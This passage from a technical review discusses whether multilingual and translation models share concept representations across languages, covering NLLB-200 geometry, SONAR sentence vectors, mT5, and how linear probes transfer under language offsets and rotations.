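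Some evidence for a shared form comes from word alignment, the task of linking each word in a sentence to its counterpart in a translation. *TransAlign* (2025) fine-tunes the NLLB encoder for this task and uses the links to carry word labels from one language to another. Its average score was 80.0, compared with 78.7 for AccAlign, a rival aligner, on languages that both systems had seen in training. A larger NLLB encoder did no better than the one with 600 million parameters. The encoder's vectors can therefore be used to match words across languages, but the fine-tuning may have created part of the agreement.

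### The geometry of NLLB-200

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured the agreement without any further training. He used the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, whose encoder has 12 layers, and 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words such as "water", "dog" and "night". For each concept in each of 135 languages, he averaged the vectors of the word's tokens at the last encoder layer. He then split each average e into four parts:

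e = ē + μ_c + o_ℓ + ε

Here ē is the mean over all concepts and languages. The concept part μ_c for "water" is the mean of the 135 vectors for water, minus ē. The offset o_ℓ for Turkish is the mean of its 101 vectors, minus ē. The remainder ε is whatever these parts leave over. This is the sum of a concept part and a language part that Dumas and colleagues used, with a common mean and an error term. Because every concept appears in every language, the total variation around ē divides exactly into three shares:

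| Input | Concept | Language offset | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

For the second row, Mathewson put each foreign word into "I saw a … near the river" and set the language tag to the word's own language. The surrounding English words brought the languages' representations closer together, so the first row is a better guide to how the encoder represents the languages themselves. But the first row's input is also unusual for a translation system, which normally gets whole sentences in one language. Mathewson recommends repeating the analysis on such sentences.

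The remainder is large and partly systematic. Mathewson compared the remainders of related words within each language, such as "man" and "woman". For words alone, the average cosine was 0.23 for related words and about zero for unrelated ones. Related concepts therefore seem to shift together within a language, which a single offset per language can't capture.

To measure how well concepts separate, he divided the average cosine distance between different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept in two languages. A ratio near 1 means that the Turkish and Korean words for water, for example, are hardly closer to each other than two different concepts are. For words alone the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 he got after shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting each language's mean vector raised it to 2.46. The ratio reached 2.60 when he compared only languages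 with different scripts, so shared spelling doesn't explain the rise.

Language offsets explain only about half of the rise. Subtracting a language's mean removes both the common mean ē and the language offset o_ℓ, and a large common mean gives all vectors high cosine similarity. As a control, Mathewson subtracted only ē, which raised the ratio to 1.76. Also removing the offsets raised it to 2.46.

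He also tracked words from 39 of the languages through the encoder, placing them in the English sentence. The average cosine between words for the same concept was 0.35 after the first layer (layer 0), peaked at 0.86 at layer 10, and fell to 0.80 at layer 11, the last. Between layers 6 and 10, the distance between languages fell from 0.240 to 0.136, while the distance between concepts hardly changed (0.466 to 0.462). The shared English context could raise the cosine by making all vectors more alike without aligning their meanings, but that would have shrunk both distances.

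At the last layer, the distance between concepts grew by about the same proportion as the distance between languages, so the fall there doesn't mean that concepts became harder to separate. Pronouns and verbs accounted for most of the fall. A peak this close to the end fits the prediction from the training task, but it is evidence about translation only if a model without translation training peaks earlier.

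Agreement also varies by concept. After a correction for crowding, the average cosine between languages was 0.77 for words for people, 0.72 for nature, 0.54 for actions and 0.45 for pronouns. Some languages have different words for "we" depending on whether it includes the listener, so low agreement on pronouns partly reflects real differences in meaning. The high figures for nouns may overstate agreement on the properties researchers usually probe for, such as negation, harm or truth, because these depend on grammar or on a whole statement.

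One of Mathewson's measurements is similar to a probe, though he fitted none. Subtracting the vector for "fire" from the vector for "water" in the same language cancels the offset and leaves a direction between the two concepts. He did this for 22 pairs of words in the English sentence, compared each language's direction with the average over all languages, and found a mean cosine of 0.84. If the languages deviate from the average independently, the cosine between two languages' directions would be about 0.84², or 0.71. Under the Gaussian model used earlier, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 in its own language would then reach about 0.88 in another. For scores that depend on a threshold, the threshold would have to be refitted.

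The cosine was 0.89 for languages with plenty of text and 0.80 for the others, so training on translation doesn't remove the disadvantage of languages with less text. The study also didn't compare against a causal model. Dumas and colleagues found a similar separation of concept and language in Llama 2, so we can't conclude from the additive pattern alone that translation training produced it.

### Squeezing a sentence into one vector

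A few models do drop the token sequence. SONAR, by Duquenne and colleagues, starts from the 1-billion-parameter NLLB-200. It averages the encoder's token vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder generates the whole translation from that vector alone.

The vector can keep the meaning of a sentence while losing some of its wording. In one example, Duquenne and colleagues encoded a long English sentence about a diabetes researcher and decoded it back into English. All the names and institutions survived, but "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages". The decoder may have filled in some details using patterns it learned from English text, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the vector contained everything.

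SONAR tests the training argument more directly than Mathewson's geometry does, because it compares several training tasks on the same architecture. Each version started from NLLB-200. One test measured how often a sentence's vector was closer to the wrong English sentence than to its own translation, and a harder one added altered English sentences, for example with a different number or name. The two right-hand columns give BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a reference text. All figures are averages over the 200 languages.

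| Training tasks | Wrong match | Wrong match, harder test | Reproducing the input (BLEU) | Translating into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.3% | 19.6% | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Translation and copying | 15.9% | 65.7% | 94.6 | 17.6 |
| Translation and repairing damaged sentences | 2.6% | 26.2% | 41.6 | 31.6 |
| Translation and a penalty on the distance between translations | 1.3% | 14.3% | 27.2 | 31.7 |

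Copying a sentence rewards the encoder for keeping its language and exact wording. When Duquenne and colleagues added this task, the model became almost perfect at reproducing its input, but vectors for translations moved apart and translation into English became much worse. The architecture, the starting weights and the sentences stayed the same, so the training task must be responsible for most of the change. (The copying version trained for half as many steps, because it converged quickly.)

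Duquenne and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the representations were no longer language-agnostic, since 84 per cent of sentences still matched their own translation rather than any of about a thousand others. The result suggests why a causal model might share less between languages, because predicting the next token, like copying, usually keeps the input and output in one language. But the experiment didn't include next-token prediction, which is a different task from copying a whole sentence from one vector.

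The original NLLB-200 was not trained to use averaged vectors, but its averages led to the wrong sentence in only 3.7 per cent of cases on the easier test, compared with 49.6 per cent on the harder one. Ordinary translation training therefore seems to make averaged vectors agree on the gist of a sentence, but not on details that a concept probe may need. Averaging probably loses some of those details, because further training with a single vector cut the error rate on the harder test to 19.6 per cent.

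The final version of SONAR was trained with translation, the distance penalty and a little repair of damaged sentences. A distance penalty alone could collapse every sentence to the same vector, but the other tasks prevent this because the decoder has to tell the sentences apart. SONAR's agreement between languages is therefore partly a result of training for agreement, so it is weaker evidence than the first row of the table of what translation produces by itself.

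### Reading English words from other languages

Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *FLiP*, tested how well linear probes transfer in SONAR. They fitted a linear map that scores every word in an English vocabulary of 100,000 words from a sentence vector u:

z = b + Wu

Each row of W is a probe for one word. If a sentence contains nine words from the vocabulary, the map's predictions are the nine highest-scoring words, and its accuracy is the share that are correct. The map was fitted on vectors of English sentences and then applied to vectors of their translations, where it should still predict the English words.

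The map lost about 5.5 percentage points in German and French, 15 in Hindi, 24 in Bengali, 31 in Tamil and 36 in Telugu. (Kesiraju and colleagues leave it unclear whether these losses are measured against the map's score on English or the score of a map fitted in the other language.) The losses for the Indian languages are large for a model trained to represent translations similarly. Maps fitted on the other languages lost only 2 to 3.5 points when applied to English, except the Telugu map, which lost 9.5. So even in a translation encoder, the source language affects how well a map transfers, and English isn't always the best choice.

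A language offset could cause part of the loss. Adding o_ℓ to u changes each word's score by a fixed amount that differs between words. The same wrong words could then score highest for every Telugu sentence, even if the probe directions were right. Subtracting the mean Telugu vector first, as Mathewson did with NLLB-200, would show how much of the loss remains. Comparisons between the languages are rough because the German and French sentences come from the European Parliament and the Indian ones from another collection.

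### Predicting sentences instead of tokens

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model built on SONAR. It uses the vectors of the sentences so far to predict the vector of the next sentence, which SONAR's decoder can then turn into text in any of its languages. The model still works from left to right, but it never has to predict words in a particular language.

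*Large Concept Models* uses "concept" to mean the content of a whole sentence. The concepts that linear probes target, such as negation or harm, are much narrower and are shared by many different sentences. A model could predict sentence vectors well without having a separate direction for negation. It would also inherit SONAR's weaknesses, including any poor alignment of Telugu or Tamil with English.

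A later version adds images and video. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu et al.) reports that this version matched leading vision-language models on captioning and question answering, and did significantly better than them in 61 of 62 languages. We would expect this if SONAR's vectors let the model apply what it learned in one language to others. But the systems also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of shared vectors.

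### Models trained to fill gaps

Some encoder-decoders, such as mT5, are not trained to translate. Google trained mT5 on text in 101 languages with some stretches of words removed, which the decoder had to supply. These words are in the same language as the surrounding text, so mT5 never has to produce English from French input. The argument from translation therefore applies to it only weakly, although its encoder also processes text in both directions.

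Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, compared mT5 before and after fine-tuning on translation. At several layers, they sorted each language's word vectors into 600 clusters, such as a cluster of colours. They called a German cluster aligned if at least 80 per cent of its words had a likely translation in the same English cluster. In the original mT5, up to 20 per cent of clusters were aligned in the encoder and fewer than 3 per cent in the decoder. Fine-tuning raised the share noticeably, especially in higher layers.

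Fine-tuning only on French and English also brought German and Spanish clusters closer to English ones. On one set of test sentences, this model translated German into English with a BLEU score of 28.2, compared with 39.9 for a model fine-tuned on German and almost zero for the original mT5. Translation training on one pair of languages can therefore strengthen a similarity that already partly exists between other pairs.

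Tasks other than translation can also align concepts across languages. When Mousi and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT to recognise names in German and English, up to 42 per cent of its clusters were aligned. Requiring the same labels in two languages may be enough to produce this alignment, at least for the distinctions the labels depend on.

Mousi and colleagues also clustered words from two languages together and counted a cluster as mixed if each language made up at least 30 per cent of its words. After fine-tuning on translation, fewer than 20 per cent of the decoder's clusters were mixed, and fewer than 5 per cent in its last layers. This supports the original argument that the encoder produces a shared code and the decoder turns it into a particular language. It doesn't show that the decoder uses the shared clusters, because they didn't intervene on those clusters.

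In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) intervened on activations to compare mT5 with two multilingual causal models, XGLM and EuroLLM. They used simple facts that each model could complete correctly. In one test, they copied the activation of the last token from an English prompt such as "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). At some layers, this kind of copying made all three models give the answer for the second prompt's subject in the first prompt's language, here the English spelling "Berlin".

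The copied activation supplied the output language, while the subject, Germany, still came from the Spanish prompt. In mT5, the encoder produces the vectors for that subject, so its Spanish vectors worked with a request formed in English. This is causal evidence for a shared form, even in an encoder that was never trained on translation. The same test gave the same result in the causal language models, though, so this form of sharing doesn't depend on having an encoder.

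In the causal models, the last token first encoded what the prompt asked for, such as a capital, and only later encoded the language of the answer. Fierro and colleagues could therefore copy the request for a capital from an English prompt into a Spanish one and get the capital in Spanish. In mT5's decoder, both kinds of information arrived at around layers 15 to 21 and were hardly ever separated in this way.

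Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's decoder doesn't have to collect the information in stages, because the encoder's finished output is available at every decoder layer. In a causal model, the activations at the subject change from layer to layer, so training may favour attending to each piece of information when it is clearest. They couldn't determine whether mT5 combines the request and the language into one representation or only adds them at the same depth.

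## What a failed or successful transfer test shows

Much of the evidence for all four positions comes from transfer scores, but a low score doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the concept in the other language. The model may instead represent the concept there along the same direction but in a different place, or along a different direction.

### Offset, rotation and absence

Suppose activations have two dimensions. English sentences with the concept lie at (2, 0) and those without it at (−2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 scores them 2 and −2, so it classifies every sentence correctly.

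In a language with an offset of (−5, 3), the sentences lie at (−3, 3) and (−7, 3). The English probe scores them −3 and −7 and labels them all negative. As in the earlier example of negation in Vietnamese, accuracy drops to 50 per cent while AUROC stays at 1. Subtracting the language's mean, (−5, 3), moves the sentences back to (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where the probe labels them correctly.

In a language whose representations are rotated relative to English, the sentences lie at (0, 2) and (0, −2). The probe ignores the second coordinate and gives every sentence a score of 0, so AUROC is 0.5. Centring changes nothing because the mean is already (0, 0). A quarter turn clockwise would bring the sentences to the English positions. Researchers can learn this turn from pairs of translated sentences, without knowing which ones contain the concept.

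If the model doesn't represent the concept in a language, both kinds of sentence lie at the same point, say (1, 1). No direction separates them, so even a probe fitted on labelled text in that language fails.

| Test | Offset | Rotation | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English probe: accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| English probe: AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| English probe after centring: accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |
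| English probe after centring and a learned rotation: accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Probe fitted in the language itself: accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the three. The test in the last row is the one missing from the refusal study by Oppong and colleagues.

Real languages usually combine an offset with a rotation. If R is the rotation and o is the offset, a sentence with the English activation h has the activation Rh + o in the other language, and the English probe gives it the score

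s = w·Rh + w·o + b

The term w·o matters only for the threshold. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an offset in a random direction has only about 1/64 of its length along w, so an offset must be large, or related to the concept, to push many sentences across the threshold.

The table simplifies two results. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that the probe's direction is more than 90 degrees from the correct one, or that the labels are swapped. If a probe trained in the language being tested fails, that rules out only a linear representation at the layer and token tested. For example, if sentences with the concept lay at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and those without it at (0, 2) and (0, −2), a curved boundary could separate them but a linear probe could not.

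### How much of the loss is an offset?

Offsets do exist. For example, Mathewson separated concepts in NLLB-200 much better after subtracting each language's mean. The best evidence for probes in causal models comes from *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026), which measured ranking and scale separately. The study used 3,000 mathematics problems in English and nine other languages. Each probe read the last token of a problem and predicted the share of a model's answers that would be correct. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the nine non-English languages.

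| Probe fitted on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| All ten languages, with the same total number of examples | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| The test language | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English probe ranks the problems almost as well as a local one. Under the Gaussian model used earlier, the two AUROCs imply a cosine of about 0.87 between the English direction and the local ones, so most of the direction transfers. However, the English probe's calibration error is four times as large as the local probe's, which shows that the scale does not transfer.

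Paganelli and colleagues then adjusted the English probe's scale and threshold using labelled problems from all ten languages. This lowered the calibration error only to 0.099. But they fitted a single adjustment for all the languages, which can't correct an offset that differs between Thai and Turkish. A separate adjustment for each language would show how much of the error comes from offsets.

Even the single adjustment helped when the team used probes to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each problem. When they ignored cost, the English probes led to correct answers 80.8 per cent of the time, the adjusted probes 85.0 per cent and those fitted on all ten languages 86.6 per cent.

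Centring would be the wrong repair here because it assumes that the concept is equally common in both samples. Qwen3-4B solved 72 per cent of the English problems but only 14.5 per cent of the Swahili ones. Moving the average Swahili activation onto the English average would give both languages the same average score, so the probe would predict about 72 per cent success in Swahili. Similarly, if a researcher estimated the mean Hindi activation from harmful prompts alone, subtracting it would remove part of the harm signal along with the offset.

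*SHIFT* (2026), a paper on multilingual document search, compares centring with a stronger repair that deletes the main language directions. Deletion can weaken the concept if those directions overlap with the concept's own direction. In the example with the offset of (−5, 3), deleting the offset's direction leaves the English probe with scores of 0.53 and −0.53. The probe still classifies every example correctly, but the gap between the classes is only about a quarter of what it was, whereas centring leaves it unchanged. With noisy activations, the smaller gap could reduce accuracy a lot.

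### Learning a rotation from translations

Researchers used linear maps between languages long before they probed today's models, at first to match word vectors from separate monolingual models. The standard method puts the centred activations of n sentences in one language into the rows of a matrix A, and those of their English translations into the rows of B. It then looks for the rotation R (which may include a reflection) that brings A closest to B:

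minimise ‖AR − B‖, with RᵀR = I

The singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ gives the solution R = UVᵀ. The constraint RᵀR = I preserves all distances, so the map can't stretch a weak signal or create a separation between classes that wasn't there.

Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, applied this method to 4,397 noun concepts in English and six other languages. They fitted the map on 3,000 concepts and tested whether it placed the words for the rest, such as French "lézard", closest to their English counterparts, in this case "lizard". Without any map, 59 per cent of French words in Llama 2 13B were closest to the right English word when the activations came from a prompt asking for a one-word summary of the concept.

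They also fitted maps on all the concepts, including the test ones, to find the best a linear map could do. This ceiling was similar across languages, so they conclude that nearly all the concept spaces align equally well with English. That conclusion is doubtful because Llama 2 13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, more than the number of concepts. A fitted rotation could therefore give even random vectors a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with arbitrary partners, enough to match nearly all of them correctly. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but a high ceiling is still weak evidence of a shared structure.

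The concepts left out of the fitting give a better test. For abstract nouns, the map for Llama 2 13B matched 63 per cent of French words to the right English word, 26 per cent of Japanese words and 2 per cent of Thai words. For Aya-101, an encoder-decoder built for 101 languages, the figures were 58, 36 and 33 per cent. A rotation learned from some concepts therefore often works for others in French, but in Llama 2 it rarely works in Thai.

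Some rotation can always take a concept probe's direction in one language to its direction in another, so fitting a rotation with concept labels would prove nothing. A rotation is informative if researchers learn it from translations, without using concept labels, and it then works on new sentences.

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, came close to such a test. They asked eight models whether claims were true, using 1,500 claims in eight languages, and scored each claim by how much more likely the model was to output the token for "true" than the token for "false". This score depends on a fixed direction in the final layer, which plays the same role as an English probe. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score's AUROC was 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. A probe fitted on Arabic activations reached 0.871, so the concept was still present in Arabic.

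They then learned a shift and a rotation from 750 claims paired with their English versions and applied them at three layers while the model processed new Arabic claims. The AUROC rose to 0.841. Several control experiments, averaged over all the models and the seven languages other than English, suggest that the pairing of claims was essential:

| Change to the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
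| Shift and rotation learned from translations | 0.853 |
| Linear map without the rotation constraint | 0.786 |
| Random rotation of the same size | 0.658 |
| Rotation learned from mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The comparison somewhat favours the learned rotation, because the control experiments used layers that Ahmad and colleagues had chosen for it using labels. But that can hardly explain such a large gap between matched and mismatched claims.

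The rotation alone produced 74 per cent of the improvement and the shift alone produced 43 per cent, which add up to more than 100 because the two effects overlap. The shift can improve AUROC here because the later layers are nonlinear, so they respond differently when the activations are moved.

The rotation was fitted on claims of the same kind as the test claims, half of them true and half false, so it may have matched the languages well mainly along the directions that matter for judging facts. Learning it from unrelated text, such as weather reports, would be a harder test of whether one rotation relates the two languages as a whole. The rotation also barely helped DeepSeek 67B in Arabic, where AUROC rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. Only a probe trained on Arabic could show whether the rotation was wrong or the information was missing.

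### When a probe works for the wrong reason

A high transfer score can also mislead if the probe relies on something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that estimate how well language learners write lost accuracy on collections of texts they had not been fitted on, apparently because they had learned to use topic and language as shortcuts. If the same shortcuts work in English and the test language, the probe transfers whether or not the languages share the concept. Length and notation could be such shortcuts in the mathematics problems of Civelli and colleagues.

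A probe fitted on several languages can use the language of a problem as a shortcut. The ten-language probe of Paganelli and colleagues could have improved its calibration just by detecting Swahili and predicting a low success rate. This wouldn't help it rank one Swahili problem above another, and its AUROC was indeed only 0.012 higher than the English probe's, while its calibration error was about a third as large. An AUROC computed over all languages together would have mixed the probe's ability to tell languages apart with its ability to rank problems within a language. Researchers should therefore calculate AUROC within each language and then average the results, as Paganelli and colleagues did.

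### Four measures of sharing

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a concept by measuring the overall similarity between two languages' activations. The results can differ sharply from those of a probe. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) reports results for a probe that was fitted on English to identify an entity's type in a Gemma model. Guessing would score 25 per cent. At layer 19, the probe scored 71 per cent in Danish, 61 in Swahili, 54 in Amharic and 26 in Yoruba. SVCCA, which measures whether two sets of activations vary together, was between 0.62 and 0.69 for all twelve languages tested. At layer 59, the probe scored only 32 per cent even in Danish, so someone who tested only that layer might conclude that no language shares the concept with English.

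Holmström and colleagues compared four such measures on their 21 causal models and correlated each with the models' accuracy in other languages. The middle columns of the table follow from the definitions.

| Measure | What it compares | Does an offset change it? | Does a rotation change it? | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | The distances between sentences in one language with those between their translations | No | No | 0.14 |
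| ANC | Each dimension's values for sentences with its values for their translations | No | Yes | 0.84 |
| GMM dominance | How often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |
| ILO | How often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

CKA is the only one of the four measures that rotations don't affect, and its correlation with transfer is close to zero. This makes sense, because a rotation preserves the distances between sentences but can make a classifier fitted on English fail.

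Holmström and colleagues attribute the disagreements to anisotropy, arguing that the direction common to all activations inflates CKA. But their CKA formula subtracts the mean first, which removes any common shift. A better explanation is that a few directions with very large variation dominate the result.

Their explanation for GMM dominance is more convincing. The procedure first keeps only the directions that together account for 98 per cent of the variation. In Qwen3-8B, only two directions remain. A probe for language identity does no better than guessing in those two, but is 96 to 99 per cent accurate in the discarded directions. So the clusters overlap because the procedure discards the differences between languages.

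Those small remaining directions can also encode a concept. Suppose two directions have a variance of 10,000 each and the other 4,094 have a variance of 0.09 each. The first two then account for 98 per cent of the variation. If a concept moves activations by +1 or −1 along one of the others, the classes are nearly seven standard deviations apart, and a probe separates them almost perfectly even though that direction contains only about 0.005 per cent of the total variation.

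ILO, short for Interlingual Local Overlap, uses all the directions. For each token, it finds the five activations with the highest cosine similarity in a pool of ten languages. The bridge score B is the share of a language's tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages. The reach score Q is the share of the other nine languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens. The two combine as

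ILO = 2BQ / (B + Q)

averaged over the languages. With 10,000 tokens per language, Q is probably close to 1. An ILO of 0.63 then means that about 46 per cent of tokens have such mixed neighbours, and an ILO of 0.15 means about 8 per cent.

| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variation | GMM dominance | ILO | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
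| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The activations of OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B lie in equally narrow cones, and nearly all the variation in Qwen3-8B's activations lies in two directions. Yet probes transfer much better across languages in Qwen3-8B than in OPT-6.7B. So neither a narrow cone nor a few dominant directions is enough to show representational collapse.

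ILO's correlation with transfer was still 0.84 after correcting for model size and 0.78 without the OPT models. ILO was also the only measure significantly related to transfer when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family. Subtracting the mean of all activations changed it by at most 0.010, so the common shift doesn't inflate it.

Still, ILO can't replace a probe test, because a low ILO may reflect offsets alone. In the two-dimensional example, an offset of (−5, 3) moves the other language so far from English that its sentences would have no English neighbours, even though the two languages share exactly the same concept direction. Transfer in this study also meant retraining a whole model on English tasks, which can change the activations, whereas a frozen probe is applied to the activations as they are. The 21 models come from only five families, and the ten languages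 all have plenty of text online.

### Transfer falls with distance, but so does the probe

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Saman Rahbar asked whether probes transfer less well between languages whose grammars differ more. He applied each of his 17 agreement probes for XGLM-1.7B to the other 16 languages, which gave 272 ordered pairs. He took the distance between each two languages from a database of grammatical features, in which English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

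Accuracy fell with distance (correlation −0.66), but failed probes weaken this as evidence that similar languages share more. The four probes that failed in their own language were those for Hindi (0.375), Urdu (0.433), Turkish (0.493) and Arabic (0.497), which are four of the five languages that differ most from the rest of the sample. As with Oriya earlier, poor transfer involving these languages doesn't show whether they share a direction with the others.

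Without these four languages, the correlation was −0.47, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Failed probes may not explain the whole difference, because dropping the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even if every probe works. Rahbar checked all 2,380 ways of leaving out four languages. Only three others narrowed the range as much, and they weakened the correlation about as much or more, so the effect of failed probes can't be separated from the effect of a narrower range in this sample.

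The failures may have ordinary causes. Hindi's score of 0.375 is too far below 0.5 to be chance, and Rahbar suspects swapped labels or a probe that reads the wrong token. In Arabic, the verb often comes before its subject. A causal model like XGLM has not yet read the subject when it processes the verb, so no probe at the verb could detect the error. This word order can't explain the failures in Hindi, Urdu or Turkish, where the verb usually comes last. Rahbar tested only one layer and one token position, and another layer or position might have worked.

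He also steered the model by adding one language's probe direction while it processed sentences in another. He measured the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of its ungrammatical version. Compared with random directions of the same size, a language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 nats more, and directions from other languages raised it by 2.85 nats more. The advantage seemed to shrink with distance (correlation −0.22; p = 0.0006 in a test that treats the 272 pairs as independent).

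However, the pairs are not independent. Each language appears in 32 of them, 16 times as the source and 16 times as the target. If the Turkish direction happens to be poor, 16 results are low at once. Because Turkish is also far from most of the other languages, this one accident looks like 16 separate confirmations of a trend.

A fairer test keeps each language's results together. It keeps the table of steering results fixed, randomly reassigns the 17 language names in the table of distances and recalculates the correlation. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share with a correlation at least as strong as the real one. For steering, p = 0.155, so there is no reliable trend. The fall in probe accuracy over all 17 languages remains significant, with p = 0.0001. Even this test somewhat overstates significance, because it treats Hindi and Urdu as unrelated although their grammars are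 nearly identical.

An offset that grows with distance could explain why accuracy falls while steering shows no clear trend. Rahbar scored transfer by accuracy, which depends on the threshold, whereas steering uses only the direction. His data would allow a simple check, since every correct sentence has an ungrammatical twin. Comparing the probe's scores for the two twins cancels the offset:

(w·h₁ + b) − (w·h₂ + b) = w·(h₁ − h₂)

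If the fall with distance disappeared in this comparison, the languages would share the direction and differ mainly in the threshold.

The steering results also complicate the last row of the table of tests. Averaged over the languages they steered, the directions from all 17 languages did better than random ones, including the four whose probes failed on their own language. Those four directions may therefore contain information about agreement that the probes' accuracy didn't reveal. But random directions are a weak comparison, because most of them point where real activations hardly vary. A comparison with directions from probes fitted on shuffled labels would show whether the Hindi direction works because of the information it contains about agreement.

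## Whether the concept is missing or present but not used

A model can answer wrongly in Japanese even though a probe fitted on Japanese text finds the relevant concept in its activations. In that case, the concept is present but the model doesn't use it. Knowing where in the network the processing goes wrong helps distinguish this from a missing concept, because failures at different locations would produce different probe results.

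| Where the processing fails | Probe fitted in the language | English probe, unchanged | The concept is |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way in: early layers don't assemble the words | Fails at every layer | Fails | Missing |
| In the middle layers: the model reads the words but doesn't work out the concept | Fails for this concept, works for simpler ones | Fails | Missing |
| In the middle layers: the model works out the concept but represents it in a different place or direction | Works | Fails, or works only after centring or a rotation | Present but not used |
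| On the way out: later layers don't turn the concept into the right word | Works | Works in the middle layers | Present but not used |

These failures can also occur together. A model that assembles Amharic words badly may still form a weak representation of a concept, which its later layers then don't use.

### Entailment in Japanese

The clearest example of a model failing at a task while a probe works is in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. The thesis tested whether models recognise that one sentence follows from another. For example, if a woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head, it follows that she is wearing an Egyptian headdress.

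The thesis compares two causal models. The developers of Olmo 3 7B filtered its web text to keep only English, although some Japanese probably slipped through. Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, was deliberately trained on multilingual data, 1.8 per cent of it Japanese. Both models were given 4,906 pairs of sentences in four languages, with instructions in the same language as the pair, and had to answer "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The probes were fitted on 4,439 other pairs, then applied at the last token of the same prompts.

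The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three answers equal weight. Always answering "neutral", the most common label, scores about 0.25. The table gives the probes' scores at the final layer. The control probes were trained to predict a random label for the first noun in each pair, and their scores are calculated from the selectivities in the thesis.

| Language | Olmo 3: prompted | Olmo 3: probe | Olmo 3: control probe | Tiny Aya: prompted | Tiny Aya: probe |
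|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Part of the gap between Olmo's prompted answers and the probe has nothing to do with language. The answers score 0.65 below the probe in Japanese, but they also score 0.20 below it in English. The probe had thousands of labelled examples from which to learn the distinctions used in this dataset.

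All but 2.5 per cent of Olmo's Japanese answers were valid labels. Its F1 was 0.05 for "neutral" and 0.29 for "contradiction". A model that always answered "contradiction" would get 0.28 for that label, so Olmo probably gave this answer to most pairs, regardless of their content. It may not have understood the Japanese instructions or label words. Giving the instructions in English and only the sentence pairs in Japanese would test this.

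The failure seems to occur at the end of the network. The output matrix's rows for the three labels act as a built-in linear probe. In Japanese this probe fails, but a probe fitted on last-layer activations succeeds. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama 3.2 3B judged Arabic claims.

It is less certain that the successful probe detects entailment. Olmo's selectivity in Japanese is 0.14, the lowest of the four languages, although Ramos Fernandez describes it as high. The control task also doesn't rule out the most obvious shortcut, which is to rely on repeated tokens and negation words. In the Japanese pairs, the two sentences share about 60 per cent of their tokens when the label is "entailment", 55 per cent when it is "contradiction" and only 27 per cent when it is "neutral". Negation words often mark a contradiction. A model can detect repeated tokens without knowing any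 Japanese, so a probe might score well using these two cues alone. A classifier given only these cues would show how much of the 0.82 they explain.

Still, Olmo's activations contained information that it didn't use. Even if they encoded only word overlap and negation, answers based on those cues would have scored above 0.17.

### An English probe on Japanese activations

Ramos Fernandez also tested the probes across languages, and plotted the results without giving exact figures. In Olmo, probes fitted on English, Spanish or Dutch did poorly on Japanese in all layers. Yet the English and Japanese probes had similar weights, with a cosine that peaked at around 0.6 in the middle layers. The control probes were also fitted on the same sentence pairs and labels in every language, but their cosine stayed below 0.2, so the similarity doesn't come just from fitting probes on translations of the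 same text.

An offset could explain why probes with similar directions transfer badly. After only two further passes over labelled examples in the new language, the probes improved a lot, although their weights hardly changed (the cosine with the original weights was at least 0.998). Suppose the new language shifts all activations by 100 units at right angles to w, and two classes lie 2 units apart along w. Tilting w until the cosine is 0.998 can change every score by

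100 × √(1 − 0.998²) ≈ 6.3

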